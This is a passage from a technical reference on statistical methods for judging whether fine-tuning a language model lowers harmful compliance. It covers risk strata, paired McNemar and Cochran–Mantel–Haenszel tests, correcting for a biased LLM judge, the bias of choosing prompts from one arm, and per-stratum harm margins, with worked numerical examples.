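The results could easily be worse with prompts, because the algorithms may have fewer events to learn from. Each simulated trial had 330 deaths among 600 patients, but if both models comply with 3% of 1,000 harmful prompts, there are only about 60 harmful answers in total.

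### Quantiles of a predicted risk

An evaluator with few harmful answers can use a simpler method: predict each prompt's risk, rank the prompts and cut the ranking into equal parts. If the predictions come from earlier models, the strata are outcome-blind and can be final before either model answers. Tied predictions can make equal parts impossible, however. For example, if risk is predicted by the share of 20 earlier models that complied, it can take only 21 values. If 60% of the prompts score zero, they would have to fill three fifths of the ranking, but their scores give no basis for separating them. The evaluator could then plan to make the zeros one stratum and cut the rest in half.

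The PATH statement, a set of medical guidelines for studying how treatment effects vary, also suggests predicting risk with a good model from outside the trial when one is available. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* notes this advice, but divides the patients of a large stroke trial into quarters by predicted risk using a model built on that trial's own data.

*Outcome risk model development for heterogeneity of treatment effect analyses* (Xu, Vanghelof and colleagues, 2024) compares risk strata based on quantiles of predicted risk with strata formed by a decision tree. The data came from the US participants in ASPREE, a trial of daily aspirin in healthy older people, in which the main outcome was death, dementia or lasting physical disability. Xu and colleagues trained a decision tree and a random forest on half of these participants and used a published regression model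 as the benchmark. They then compared aspirin with placebo in the other 1,150. The regression and the forest each divided participants into five equal groups by predicted risk, while the tree's splits produced six groups.

| Method | People in the highest-risk group | Reduction in five-year risk with aspirin (95% interval) | Accuracy of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, in fifths | 230 | 15.1 points (4.0 to 26.3) | 0.67 |
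| Random forest, in fifths | 230 | 13.7 points (3.1 to 24.4) | 0.73 |
| Decision tree | 41 | 17.0 points (−5.4 to 39.4) | 0.67 |

Ranking accuracy is roughly the chance that a method gives a higher risk to someone who had the outcome than to someone who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tree ranked people about as well as the regression, but it put 668 of the 1,150 people in one group and only 41 in each of two others. The estimate for its highest-risk group was too imprecise to be useful, and a minimum group size of 40 would not have prevented this.

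Absolute benefit differed significantly between the risk groups with the regression (p = 0.033) but not with the forest (p = 0.085). Xu and colleagues conclude that the choice of method influences the analysis, though the two estimates for the highest-risk fifth are almost the same. The comparison also favours the regression, because its developers had fitted it to all 19,114 trial participants, including those in the test half, whereas the tree and the forest were trained on 1,141. The benefit itself is not well established either, because aspirin made no difference to the main outcome in the trial as a whole. Aspirin's relative effect did not vary significantly between groups with any method.

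For prompts, the choice between quantiles and a tree depends on what the strata are for. Quantiles give groups of predictable size and can draw on many weak predictors. A tree gives readable rules, such as "role-play prompts in Korean or Thai", which are easier to explain to a developer who wants to know what to fix.

### Strata for checking the judge

Evaluators sometimes also need strata to choose which responses people should rescore when a model acts as judge. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, study this problem with student essays. A language model gives every essay a score, called a surrogate outcome. People then score a sample of the essays, and the average difference between the two scores is used to correct the model's scores.

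The correction is more precise if researchers group the essays by surrogate score and sample from every group. In the first of two collections, 5,294 essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme, ChatGPT scored the essays too high throughout. In the control arm, it overrated the weakest quarter by about 0.5 points and the strongest by about 1.8. A simple random sample may contain too many essays of one kind, which would make the correction inaccurate.

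When people scored 30% of the essays, grouping the essays by ChatGPT's score cut the variance of the estimated treatment effect by about 22% compared with simple random sampling. In a second collection of 25,996 essays, grouping by both score and essay length cut the variance of the average score by about 21%. Sampling more essays from the groups where ChatGPT's errors varied most added little, even though Mozer and colleagues used the true size of that variation, which researchers would not normally know.

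The same method can correct a judge that scores harmful compliance. Suppose the judge marks 300 of a model's 1,000 responses as harmful. People rescore 100 of these and agree with the judge on 90. They also rescore 100 of the other 700 and find two harmful ones. The corrected estimate is 300 × 0.90 + 700 × 0.02 = 284 harmful responses. The evaluator then does the same for the other model.

These groups depend on the responses, and Mozer and colleagues allow different groups in each arm. That is acceptable because people score a random sample from every group and the calculation weights each group by its true size. But the groups cannot serve as risk strata. Suppose the judge marks only 100 of the tuned model's responses as harmful, and people again agree with 90% of those marks. An evaluator who compared only the responses marked harmful would find that 90% were harmful for both models and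 conclude that the fine-tune had no effect.

### Estimating risk from one arm

Researchers often want to know how a treatment affects the people who would do worst without it. They can build the risk model on the control arm alone, since the treatment has not affected anyone there. Similarly, researchers evaluating a fine-tune can predict risk from the base model's results, then check whether the training helped where the base model was most dangerous.

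*Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2013) examines studies that fit a regression to the control group, use it to predict everyone's outcome without treatment, sort people into groups by that prediction, and compare the arms within each group. The paper shows that this method can produce large errors even in a perfectly randomised trial, because it uses the control group's outcomes twice, first to form the groups and then to measure the effect.

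If a student in the control group has a bad day and scores far below similar students, the regression shifts a little towards that score. The student's own prediction falls, making the student more likely to land in the lowest group. Control students who were lucky tend to move up in the same way. Treated students' scores play no part in the regression, so their luck doesn't affect their predictions. The control average is therefore too low in the lowest group and too high in the highest, which makes the treatment look better than it is in the lowest group and worse than it is in the highest.

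This pattern is easy to mistake for evidence that a programme helps the people who need it most. A study of college grants in Wisconsin found no overall effect on whether students stayed enrolled. When students were grouped in this way, the grant seemed to raise enrolment after three years by 17 percentage points in the third least likely to stay, and to lower it by 15 points in the third most likely to stay. The press covered these results widely, but a later paper on the same programme left them out.

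Abadie and colleagues reanalysed two large American experiments. One offered job training to 1,681 men, withheld it from 849 others, and measured earnings over the next 30 months. The other put kindergarten pupils in small or regular classes and measured the year-end maths scores of 3,764 pupils, in standard deviations. The table gives the estimated effects for people with low, middle and high predicted outcomes. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

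| How they formed the groups | Job training: low, middle, high | Small classes: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the whole control group | $2,380*, −$719, $2,397 | 0.37*, 0.27*, −0.13* |
| Leave-one-out | $574, $35, $3,647* | 0.33*, 0.25*, −0.05 |
| Repeated split samples | $789, $254, $3,569* | 0.32*, 0.26*, −0.05 |
| Earnings before the experiment | $1,279, −$68, $3,972* | Not applicable |

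The first method suggests that job training worked for the men who most needed help, but the other three show the clearest benefit among the men with the best prospects. The last row is the most persuasive check, because earnings before the experiment cannot depend on anyone's luck during it. In the school experiment, the first method implies that small classes harmed the strongest pupils, while the corrected estimates show no significant effect on them.

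No one can tell from real data which estimate is right, so Abadie and colleagues also simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. In simulations based on the job-training data, the first method overstated the effect by an average of $1,018 in the lowest group and understated it by $1,082 in the highest. It gave a significant result in 15% of simulations for the lowest group and 9% for the highest, when the rate should have been 5%. With the school data, the rates were 16% and 18%.

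The bias shrinks in larger samples and grows with the number of covariates. In another simulation, the bias with 40 covariates was 0.41 standard deviations for 200 people, 0.08 for 1,000 and 0.02 for 5,000. With ten covariates and 200 people, it was 0.22. A large prompt set and a short list of covariates therefore reduce the bias, but evaluators often have a small prompt set and many covariates.

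### Two repairs, and a third for prompts

Leave-one-out predicts each control person's outcome from a regression that omits that person, so a person's bad outcome can no longer lower their own prediction. The repeated split-sample method randomly divides the control group in half, fits the regression on one half, and compares the other half with the treated group. It then averages the results over many random splits, of which Abadie and colleagues used 100.

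Leave-one-out and repeated splitting both removed nearly all the bias in the simulations, and repeated splitting gave the most precise estimates. In the job-training simulation, the average error of repeated splitting was $3 in the lowest group and $21 in the highest, compared with $88 and $97 for leave-one-out. A single split also avoids the bias, but it wastes so much data that its typical error in the lowest group was slightly larger than that of the biased method.

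Leave-one-out can fail when the covariates have only a few possible combinations. If the school data include only race, sex and eligibility for free lunches, there are eight types of pupil and only eight predictions. The boundary of the lowest group may fall exactly on one of them. Omitting a low-scoring pupil of that type raises the prediction and moves the pupil out of the group, while a high-scoring pupil of the same type stays. This creates a new bias, although the ordinary method would have worked well with so few covariates. Prompts described only by hazard category and attack technique also have few possible combinations, so repeated splits are safer for them.

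When leaving out or splitting prompts, the evaluator has to keep all language versions of a request together. Otherwise, if the results on the Korean and Thai versions are related, the base model's chance result on the Korean version could still influence the Thai version's risk stratum. If the evaluator uses a split, they should compare the two models only on requests that were not used to build the risk model.

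Evaluators can also correct this bias in a way that trialists cannot, by running the base model twice on the same prompt. They can use the first run to estimate risk and the second, sampled independently, to compare the models.

The remaining option is to build the risk model on both arms, as 5-STAR does. *Using internally developed risk models to assess heterogeneity in treatment effects* (Burke, Hayward and colleagues, 2014) considers models built on a trial's own data when no external model exists. According to Xu and colleagues, the PATH statement recommends using both arms for such models. An unusually bad result then affects the risk groups in the same way whichever arm it came from, so chance results no longer favour one arm.

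### Keeping only the prompts that the base model failed

The most extreme way to estimate risk from one arm is to test the base model, keep the prompts on which it complied, and give only those to the tuned model. A team might do this because prompts the base model already refuses seem to leave nothing to fix. It could also do this without noticing, by testing the new model on jailbreaks that worked on the old one.

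Suppose a fine-tune has no effect. Under both models, half of 1,000 harmful prompts have a 10% chance of harmful compliance and the other half have a 50% chance. Each model then complies with about 50 prompts in the first half and 250 in the second, or 300 in total. The table shows what an evaluator can expect after applying different filters.

| Prompts kept | Number | Base model complies | Tuned model complies |
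|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 30% | 30% |
| Those on which the base model complied | 300 | 100% | 43% |
| Those on which the tuned model complied | 300 | 43% | 100% |
| Those on which at least one complied | 470 | 64% | 64% |
| Those on which the base model complied in an earlier run | 300 | 43% | 43% |

In the second row, the tuned model complies with 10% of the 50 lower-risk prompts and 50% of the 250 higher-risk ones, or 5 + 125 = 130 out of 300 (43%). The useless fine-tune seems to have removed more than half of the harmful compliance because many of the prompts got into the set through bad luck, which was absent when the tuned model answered them again.

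No significance test on the filtered set would reveal the mistake. Of the 1,000 prompts, about 170 are discordant in favour of the tuned model and about 170 in favour of the base model. The filter removes the second group, so every remaining discordant prompt favours the fine-tune and the p-value is effectively zero.

A stricter filter doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator keeps only prompts on which the base model complied three times out of three, about 63 remain, nearly all from the higher-risk half. The tuned model complies with half of them, so the evaluator still sees a false drop from 100% to 50%. Choosing the prompts from an old run does work, provided that the base model answers them again for the comparison (last row of the table). The set then contains mostly higher-risk prompts, and both models are scored on answers that weren't used to select it.

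Choosing prompts from an earlier run of the base model does not remove the bias if the model always picks the most likely next word, because a new run would give the same answers. A fine-tune that makes answers to 100 prompts safer and answers to 100 others more dangerous would still look like a pure improvement. A fine-tune with no effect would not cause a false drop, since its answers would match the base model's. When the base model works this way, the evaluator should choose the prompts with a different model.

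The filter also distorts the results of a fine-tune that works. In the example at the start of this reference, the base model complied with 200 of 1,000 prompts and the tuned model with 100, including 20 that the base model had refused. The tuned model therefore complied with 80 of the 200 prompts that the base model had failed. The evaluator would report a 60% fall in compliance instead of 50%, and would miss the 20 prompts on which training made the model worse.

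### What pooled outcomes can still distort

Keeping every prompt on which at least one model complied treats the models alike, so it doesn't create a difference where none exists. It also preserves the relative effect, because it discards only prompts on which neither model complied. But it changes the size of the effect in percentage points. In the same example, 220 prompts remain, and the compliance rates are 91% and 45%, a fall of about 45 points compared with 10 in the full set.

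Strata built from pooled outcomes can have a milder form of this problem. Suppose the fine-tune lowers the chance of harmful compliance from 40% to 20% on every one of 1,000 prompts. If the covariates were detailed enough for a tree to isolate individual prompts, it might put the 520 prompts with at least one harmful answer in a high-risk stratum and the other 480 in a low-risk one. The measured reduction would still average 20 points across all prompts, but it would be 38 points in the high-risk stratum and zero in the low-risk one, although the true reduction is 20 points in both.

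The tree's significance tests and minimum group size prevent anything this extreme, but a weaker bias can remain. To avoid it when reporting how much the fine-tune helped in each stratum, an evaluator can run both models twice, form the strata from the pooled results of the first run, and measure the effects in the second. The evaluator can instead form the strata from earlier models' results. This takes no extra runs of either model, but the strata may predict their risks less well.

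## Comparing the models within strata and combining the results

Once the strata are final, the evaluator unblinds the scores and compares the two models in each stratum. In 5-STAR, this step produces time ratios, but yes-or-no scores on prompts that both models answered require a different calculation.

### The effect in one stratum

Suppose a stratum has n prompts. Only the base model complied with b of them, and only the tuned model complied with c. Give each prompt +1 if only the base model complied, −1 if only the tuned model did, and 0 if they agreed. The effect is the average of these numbers,

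d = (b − c)/n,

which is the fall in the rate of harmful compliance. The squares of the same numbers average (b + c)/n, so a single prompt's number has a variance of (b + c)/n − d². Dividing by n gives the variance of the effect:

V = (b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³.

In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, the base model alone complied with 120 and the tuned model alone complied with 20. The effect is 10 percentage points, with a standard error, √V, of 1.14 points and a 95% confidence interval of 7.8 to 12.2 points.

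The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which divides the difference between b and c by its standard error under the null hypothesis:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

Here z is 100/√140, or about 8.5. The test has several versions, which can give different p-values. The exact version is the coin-flip calculation that gave 11/1,024 for a nine-to-one split. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result, which lowers that p-value to 6/1,024. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated the error rates of these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a 5% threshold.

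| Version | Average type I error rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula above | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | None |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | None |

The exact test is so conservative that it misses real effects. In one example from Fagerland and colleagues, 22 of 161 patients had discordant results, split 16 to 6. The formula gives p = 0.033, the mid-p version 0.035 and the exact version 0.053. They recommend the mid-p version, or the formula if small violations of the threshold are acceptable. The plan should name one version, since an evaluator with few discordant prompts could otherwise decide whether the result is significant by choosing the version after unblinding.

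### Repeated answers and near-duplicate prompts

Some prompts are discordant only because the models' answers are sampled at random. If both models have a 50% chance of complying with a prompt, they will disagree half the time even though they behave identically. The evaluator can reduce this noise by sampling several answers to each prompt from each model and comparing the shares that are harmful. Under the strong null hypothesis, all the noise comes from this sampling, so using ten answers per model instead of one cuts the standard error by a factor of √10, or about three.

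When the models differ, some noise remains because the effect varies between prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated this noise from the randomness in each model's answers for many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the standard error of a difference was about 6 percentage points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers. In the case closest to a fine-tune, Wang compared two training runs from the same starting model on 500 software tasks. The z-score of their difference rose from 1.7 to 3.5 after Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive versions of each model. These tests all measured correctness, and harmful compliance may behave differently.

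With repeated answers, b and c no longer describe the data. The effect becomes the base model's harmful share minus the tuned model's, averaged over prompts, and its variance comes from the spread of those differences. Two hundred prompts with five answers each are not equivalent to 1,000 independent prompts. If m answers share a prompt, with correlation ρ between their results, treating them as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five answers and a correlation of 0.5, the true variance is three times the calculated one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, keeps all the answers to a question together when it calculates confidence intervals.

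Near-duplicate prompts cause the same problem and are easier to overlook. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that 38 of its 200 harm questions were redundant, leaving 162 distinct ones. It concludes that intervals based on 200 independent questions are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. That factor may be too low, because the duplicates come in groups, including some of 12, 9 and 7, and a group of 12 counts twelve times in the average. If the questions in each group always gave the same result, the factor would be 1.56.

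The loss of information from duplicate questions can also be concentrated in one stratum. All the duplicates in *FUSE* came from one source dataset, whose 66 questions formed 28 groups. If that dataset were a separate stratum and its duplicates always gave the same result, the stratum would provide about as much information as 12 independent questions.

For groups of related pairs, statisticians use an adjusted version of McNemar's test. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compared patients' answers with their relatives' answers to several questions each, uses one developed by Durkalski and colleagues. Applied to prompts, it takes the average difference eₖ for each request k, over all versions of that request, and calculates

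χ² = (e₁ + … + e_K)²/(e₁² + … + e_K²),

where K is the number of requests. Recall the two requests that each had five discordant versions, all favouring the tuned model. Treating the ten versions as independent gave p = 1/1,024. The adjusted test gives χ² = 2 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.08. Even that is too low with only two requests, since the chance that both go the same favourable way is one in four.

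Another option is a regression model that gives each group its own intercept, but it assumes that related prompts are equally similar in every group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that some groups are much more redundant than others. It suggests checking such a model against the standard errors from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which take the similarity within each group directly from the data.

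### When the gain depends on the judge

More prompts and more answers do not correct a judge's mistakes. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), a clinical study from July 2026, shows how much the judge can matter. Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered 300 medical questions, many of which lacked information needed for a safe answer. Each model answered every question twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with an instruction to list the missing evidence and avoid firm conclusions without it. The treatment was an instruction and not a fine-tune, but the paired analysis is the same.

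The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, scored answers for unsafe overconfidence, meaning a firm diagnosis or treatment plan that the evidence did not support. It flagged 49.3% of the ordinary answers and 24.7% of the answers with the new instruction. Of the 400 discordant pairs, 348 had only the ordinary answer flagged and 52 had only the answer with the instruction flagged. The instruction reduced the rate by 24.7 percentage points, with an interval from 21.8 to 27.7. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same 1,200 pairs, and its scores gave a reduction of 13.1 points, far below that interval.

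Across 3,534 answers, the first judge alone called 1,147 unsafe, while the second judge alone called 15 unsafe. In 46 disputed cases, two doctors who did not know which judge had given which verdict sided with the second judge every time. In a separate sample of 66 usable answers, the first judge caught all six that most of the doctors considered unsafe (sensitivity 1.00) but passed only 55% of the safe ones (specificity 0.55).

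*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct its scores. The standard correction is

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This gives (0.493 − 0.45)/0.55, or about 8%, for the ordinary answers and (0.247 − 0.45)/0.55, or −37%, for the answers with the new instruction. The negative rate is impossible, because a judge that wrongly flagged 45% of safe answers could not have flagged only 24.7% of all answers. The doctors' sample had more incomplete cases than the main comparison, and the specificity estimated from it is uncertain, but even the top of the confidence interval, 0.67, gives a negative rate. The most likely explanation is that the judge wrongly flagged ordinary answers more often than answers written under the new instruction, in which case part of the measured gain would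 be a change in the judge's errors.

The instruction did change the models' behaviour. To check whether the judge was responding only to the format, Afrasyab also tested two instructions that used the same section headings. The judge called 79.8% of answers unsafe when the instruction ordered the model to commit to an answer, and 22.9% when it advised the model to hold back. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect well, but not its size.

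A judge's errors can also reverse the result for one group. When the cases contained contradictory evidence, the instruction seemed to make Gemini's answers worse according to the first judge and better according to the second. An evaluator should therefore have people check a sample of each model's responses in each stratum, and estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for the two models. Mozer and colleagues' method uses a random sample of human scores to correct the judge's scores, without needing a formula for the judge's errors.

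In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), 90% intervals based on the uncorrected scores of a strongly biased judge never contained the true value. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used 141 responses and three judges to measure the sources of uncertainty in an average safety score. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, judges' disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%, and the wording of the judging prompt for less than 0.5%. These shares probably overstate the problem for a comparison of two models, because a judge's strictness largely cancels out when it is the same for both. Any difference in strictness between the models remains, however many prompts the evaluator adds.

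Harmless prompts need a separate analysis. On 330 questions with enough information to answer, the new instruction lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. The share fell by 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 58 for Gemini. A test that measured only overconfidence would have counted Gemini's refusals to diagnose as safe.

### Two ways of combining the strata

Mehrotra and Marceau West calculate two overall statistics. Call them U and W. U adds up the effects, each multiplied by the number of prompts in its stratum, and divides by the standard error of the total:

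U = (n₁d₁ + … + nₛdₛ)/√(n₁²V₁ + … + nₛ²Vₛ).

W first turns each effect into a z-score, zᵢ = dᵢ/√Vᵢ, and then combines the z-scores:

W = (n₁z₁ + … + nₛzₛ)/√(n₁² + … + nₛ²).

If the fine-tune has no effect in any stratum, both statistics follow the standard normal distribution in large samples. U has more power when the largest effects occur in the strata with the largest variances, and W can have more power when they occur in other strata. Since trialists seldom know which pattern to expect, 5-STAR uses the larger of the two statistics.

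Taking the larger one gives the evaluator two chances of a false positive, so the p-value needs a correction. If U and W were unrelated, the correction would nearly double a small p-value. If they always agreed, no correction would be necessary. Their correlation is

ρ = (n₁²√V₁ + … + nₛ²√Vₛ)/[√(n₁²V₁ + … + nₛ²Vₛ) × √(n₁² + … + nₛ²)],

and the larger statistic then follows the curve

f(z) = 2φ(z)Φ(z(1 − ρ)/√(1 − ρ²)),

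where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ is the area to the left of a point. The one-sided p-value is the area under f above the observed value. In the three trials that Mehrotra and Marceau West analysed in their paper, the correlation was at least 0.99, so the correction hardly mattered.

These formulas fail for a stratum without discordant prompts, because its variance is zero and its z-score is zero divided by zero. The plan's minimum number of discordant prompts per stratum prevents this.

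### Comparison with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test

Trialists more often combine yes-or-no results with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) test. With arms of equal size in every stratum, a large-sample version is

z = Σ Nᵢ(p₀ᵢ − p₁ᵢ)/[2√(Σ Nᵢp̄ᵢ(1 − p̄ᵢ))],

where Nᵢ is the number of people in stratum i, p₀ᵢ and p₁ᵢ are the event rates in the control and treatment arms, p̄ᵢ is the rate for both arms together, and Σ means adding up over the strata.

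Statisticians describe the purpose of the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) test in different ways. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes its null hypothesis as zero effect in every stratum. The FDA accepts CMH methods for estimating an effect that researchers assume is the same in every subgroup. Glimm (2026) shows in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect* that the test does not need this assumption. When the arms are of equal size, the test's numerator is proportional to the average reduction in risk, and in large samples the test keeps its error rate even if benefits in some strata cancel out harms in others. The error rate is not guaranteed when the arms differ in size.

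Glimm also compared CMH with a test that, like U, estimates the variance without assuming that the treatment has no effect. In simulated trials of 100 or 200 patients with a 2.5% threshold, CMH gave false positives 2.3% to 2.6% of the time and the other test 2.7% to 4.0%. Small strata caused most of the excess because their estimated variance can be too low, which makes a chance difference seem more convincing. These simulations used separate arms, but the same caution applies to U and W when strata have few discordant prompts. The remedy is to replace each Vᵢ with (bᵢ + cᵢ)/nᵢ², the variance under the null hypothesis.

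For prompts that both models answered, Fagerland and colleagues note that the CMH statistic equals the square of McNemar's z if every pair of answers is its own stratum. Grouping the prompts into risk strata afterwards doesn't change the statistic, because each prompt already has its own stratum. The risk strata also have no effect on U when the evaluator uses the variance under the null hypothesis, because U then reduces to the total of b minus the total of c, divided by the square root of the number of discordant prompts.

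### A worked example

Suppose an analyst who can't see the model labels has divided 1,000 harmful prompts into four risk strata, from A, where the models rarely comply, to D, where they usually do. The evaluator then unblinds the scores.

| Stratum | Prompts | Only base complied (b) | Only tuned complied (c) | Both complied | Compliance, base → tuned | Effect in points (95% interval) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
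| A | 400 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.0% → 1.5% | +0.5 (−1.0 to 2.0) | 0.63 |
| B | 300 | 24 | 12 | 21 | 15.0% → 11.0% | +4.0 (0.1 to 7.9) | 2.01 |
| C | 200 | 40 | 16 | 60 | 50.0% → 38.0% | +12.0 (4.9 to 19.1) | 3.29 |
| D | 100 | 10 | 25 | 60 | 70.0% → 85.0% | −15.0 (−26.2 to −3.8) | −2.62 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 57 | 143 | 22.3% → 20.0% | +2.3 | |

Without strata, McNemar's test gives z = 23/√137, or about 1.97, and a one-sided p-value of 0.0247, just below the 0.025 threshold. The exact version gives about 0.030, which would not be significant.

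With strata, U is 2.01 and W is 2.29, which on its own would give W a p-value of 0.011. The correlation between U and W is 0.81, much lower than in the clinical examples, because the variance in D is about 50 times the variance in A. Correcting for taking the larger statistic raises p to about 0.018. The combined test favours the tuned model more strongly than the unstratified test does, even though the fine-tune raised harmful compliance by 15 points on the most dangerous prompts.

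W is larger than U because it gives D less weight. When W is the larger statistic, 5-STAR also weights each stratum by nᵢ/√Vᵢ instead of nᵢ when estimating the overall effect. Stratum A's weight then rises from 40% to 69% and D's falls from 10% to 2.4%, which lowers the estimated overall effect from 2.3 points to 1.7.

W is poorly suited to a safety evaluation because it gives less weight to the prompts that matter most. High-risk strata tend to have many discordant prompts and therefore large variances, which reduce their weight in W. Suppose the tuned model had done even worse in D, so that it alone complied on 40 prompts and the base model alone complied on 2. The average effect over all 1,000 prompts would be zero, and so would U, but W would still be 1.45. If the question is whether the fine-tune lowered harmful compliance on average, the plan should use U alone.

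### Why strata add little power when prompts are paired

Strata increase power by removing differences in prompt risk from the comparison. If each model answers a separate set of prompts, one might by chance receive more dangerous prompts than the other. Comparing the models within strata removes most of this imbalance. The imbalance cannot occur when both models answer the same prompts. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes a paired experiment as the extreme case of a stratified one, with exactly two units in each stratum.

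The table in the worked example shows how large the difference is between having both models answer the same 1,000 prompts and having each model answer a separate set of 1,000 prompts from the same four strata. Both designs need 2,000 responses.

| Design | Standard error without strata | Standard error with strata | Cut in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | 1.83 points | 1.46 points | 36% |
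| The same prompts for both models | 1.17 points | 1.15 points | 4% |

Stratifying improves precision as much as adding 57% more prompts would if the two models are given different prompts, but only as much as adding about 4% more if they are given the same prompts. Pairing alone is also more precise than stratifying alone. An evaluator who forgot the pairing and entered all 2,000 responses into an ordinary CMH test with four strata would get z = 1.57 and miss the effect that McNemar's test detects.

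*Worth Weighting?* (2017), a paper on survey experiments, explains that grouping people after an experiment improves precision more when average outcomes differ more between the groups. For paired prompts, the outcome is the difference between the two models' scores, so strata improve precision only to the extent that the fine-tune's effect varies between them. If the effect were 2.3 points in every stratum, stratifying would not improve precision.

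Even the 4% depends on what the evaluator wants to know. U treats the numbers of prompts in the strata as fixed, at 400, 300, 200 and 100. If the prompts are instead a sample from a larger population, another sample would contain a slightly different mix, and allowing for that variation brings the statistic back to 1.97. Messing notes that the US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on other questions of the same kind.

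Stratifying can increase power more in trials with separate arms than in paired comparisons, but it can also reduce it. Kundu and Mondal (2020), in *Impact of the adjustment of stratification factors on time-to-event analyses*, simulated survival trials with 12 strata. Ignoring strata that predicted survival reduced the power of the logrank test, and so did using all 12 when there were few deaths. The loss sometimes exceeded 10%. The simulations in which 5-STAR gained power also used separate arms, so evaluators should not expect the same gain from paired prompts. They will usually gain more by sampling several answers to each prompt, and can use the strata mainly to see where the fine-tune helped and where it did harm.

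### A harm limit for each stratum

A significant result from 5-STAR means that the treatment helped in at least one stratum. In the worked example, strata B and C are enough to produce a significant result. Glimm describes a stronger reading of the one-sided CMH test, in which a significant result means that the treatment helped in at least one stratum and harmed in none. But that reading assumes that the treatment doesn't help in some strata and harm in others, so the result can't be used as evidence that such mixed effects are absent.

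5-STAR flags a stratum when its probability of benefit is below 20%, which corresponds to a z-score below −0.84. In the example, the probabilities are 74% in A, 98% in B, over 99.9% in C and 0.4% in D, so 5-STAR flags only D.

The flag depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the harm. A 0.7-point rise in harmful compliance would be enough to flag A, while flagging D would take a rise of almost 5 points. The flag can also miss a stratum with too few prompts. Suppose there were 12 prompts in D where only the base model complied and 15 where only the tuned model did. The estimated probability of benefit would be 28%, so D would not be flagged, but its interval would run from a 13-point rise in harmful compliance to a 7-point fall.

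A non-inferiority margin handles this case. The evaluator decides in advance how large a rise in harmful compliance would be tolerable in each stratum, and requires evidence that any rise is smaller. With a margin of two points, the lower end of each interval must be above −2. Strata A, B and C pass. D fails, and because its whole interval lies below −2, the data show a rise larger than the margin. In the version of D with 12 and 15 discordant prompts, D would fail because the evaluator had not ruled out a rise that large.

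The FDA's guidance on covariates also applies to non-inferiority trials, but it has no rule for choosing a margin. For prompts, the margin depends on what the harmful answers could lead to. An increase of two percentage points in harmful answers might be tolerable for requests to write insults but not for requests about weapons.

Strict margins require many prompts. If 35% of D's prompts are discordant and the fine-tune has no effect there, the evaluator needs about 6,900 prompts for an 80% chance of passing a two-point margin, but only about 275 for a ten-point margin. With an 80% chance of passing in each of the four strata, a harmless fine-tune would pass all four only 41% of the time. Evaluators can raise these chances by collecting more high-risk prompts or sampling several answers to each, but they should not widen the margin after seeing the results.

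Strata where neither model ever complies need similar care. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should change someone's beliefs about a model's harm rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 458 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 23%.

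### The weights decide the verdict

The overall effect of 2.3 points gives each stratum a weight equal to its share of the prompts, which is 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Those shares may reflect only which prompts were easy to collect. If people who misuse the model send more of the most dangerous kind, the shares might be 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%. The overall effect is then

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.3 × (−15) = −1.15 points.

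The fine-tune now appears to make the model slightly more dangerous, although no response has changed. The interval runs from −4.9 to 2.6, so the effect could be in either direction. If A, B and C keep their relative sizes, the overall effect is negative when D makes up more than 22% of the prompts.

The weights are therefore part of the estimand, and an evaluator who chose them after unblinding could report either an improvement or a deterioration. Depending on the question, the weights could reasonably be based on the requests real users send, the requests attackers send, or the damage each kind of answer could do. The plan should name one set of weights for the main result, and the evaluation report should give the effect in every stratum so that readers can apply their own.

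Equal numbers of responses from each model also keep the weights simple. When the arms differ in size from stratum to stratum, CMH gives more weight to strata where the arms are well balanced, and its result no longer matches the plain average. *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* (2024) shows that the related estimate of the risk difference still targets the average effect if the risk difference does not vary too much between strata.

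### Why odds ratios change when groups are combined

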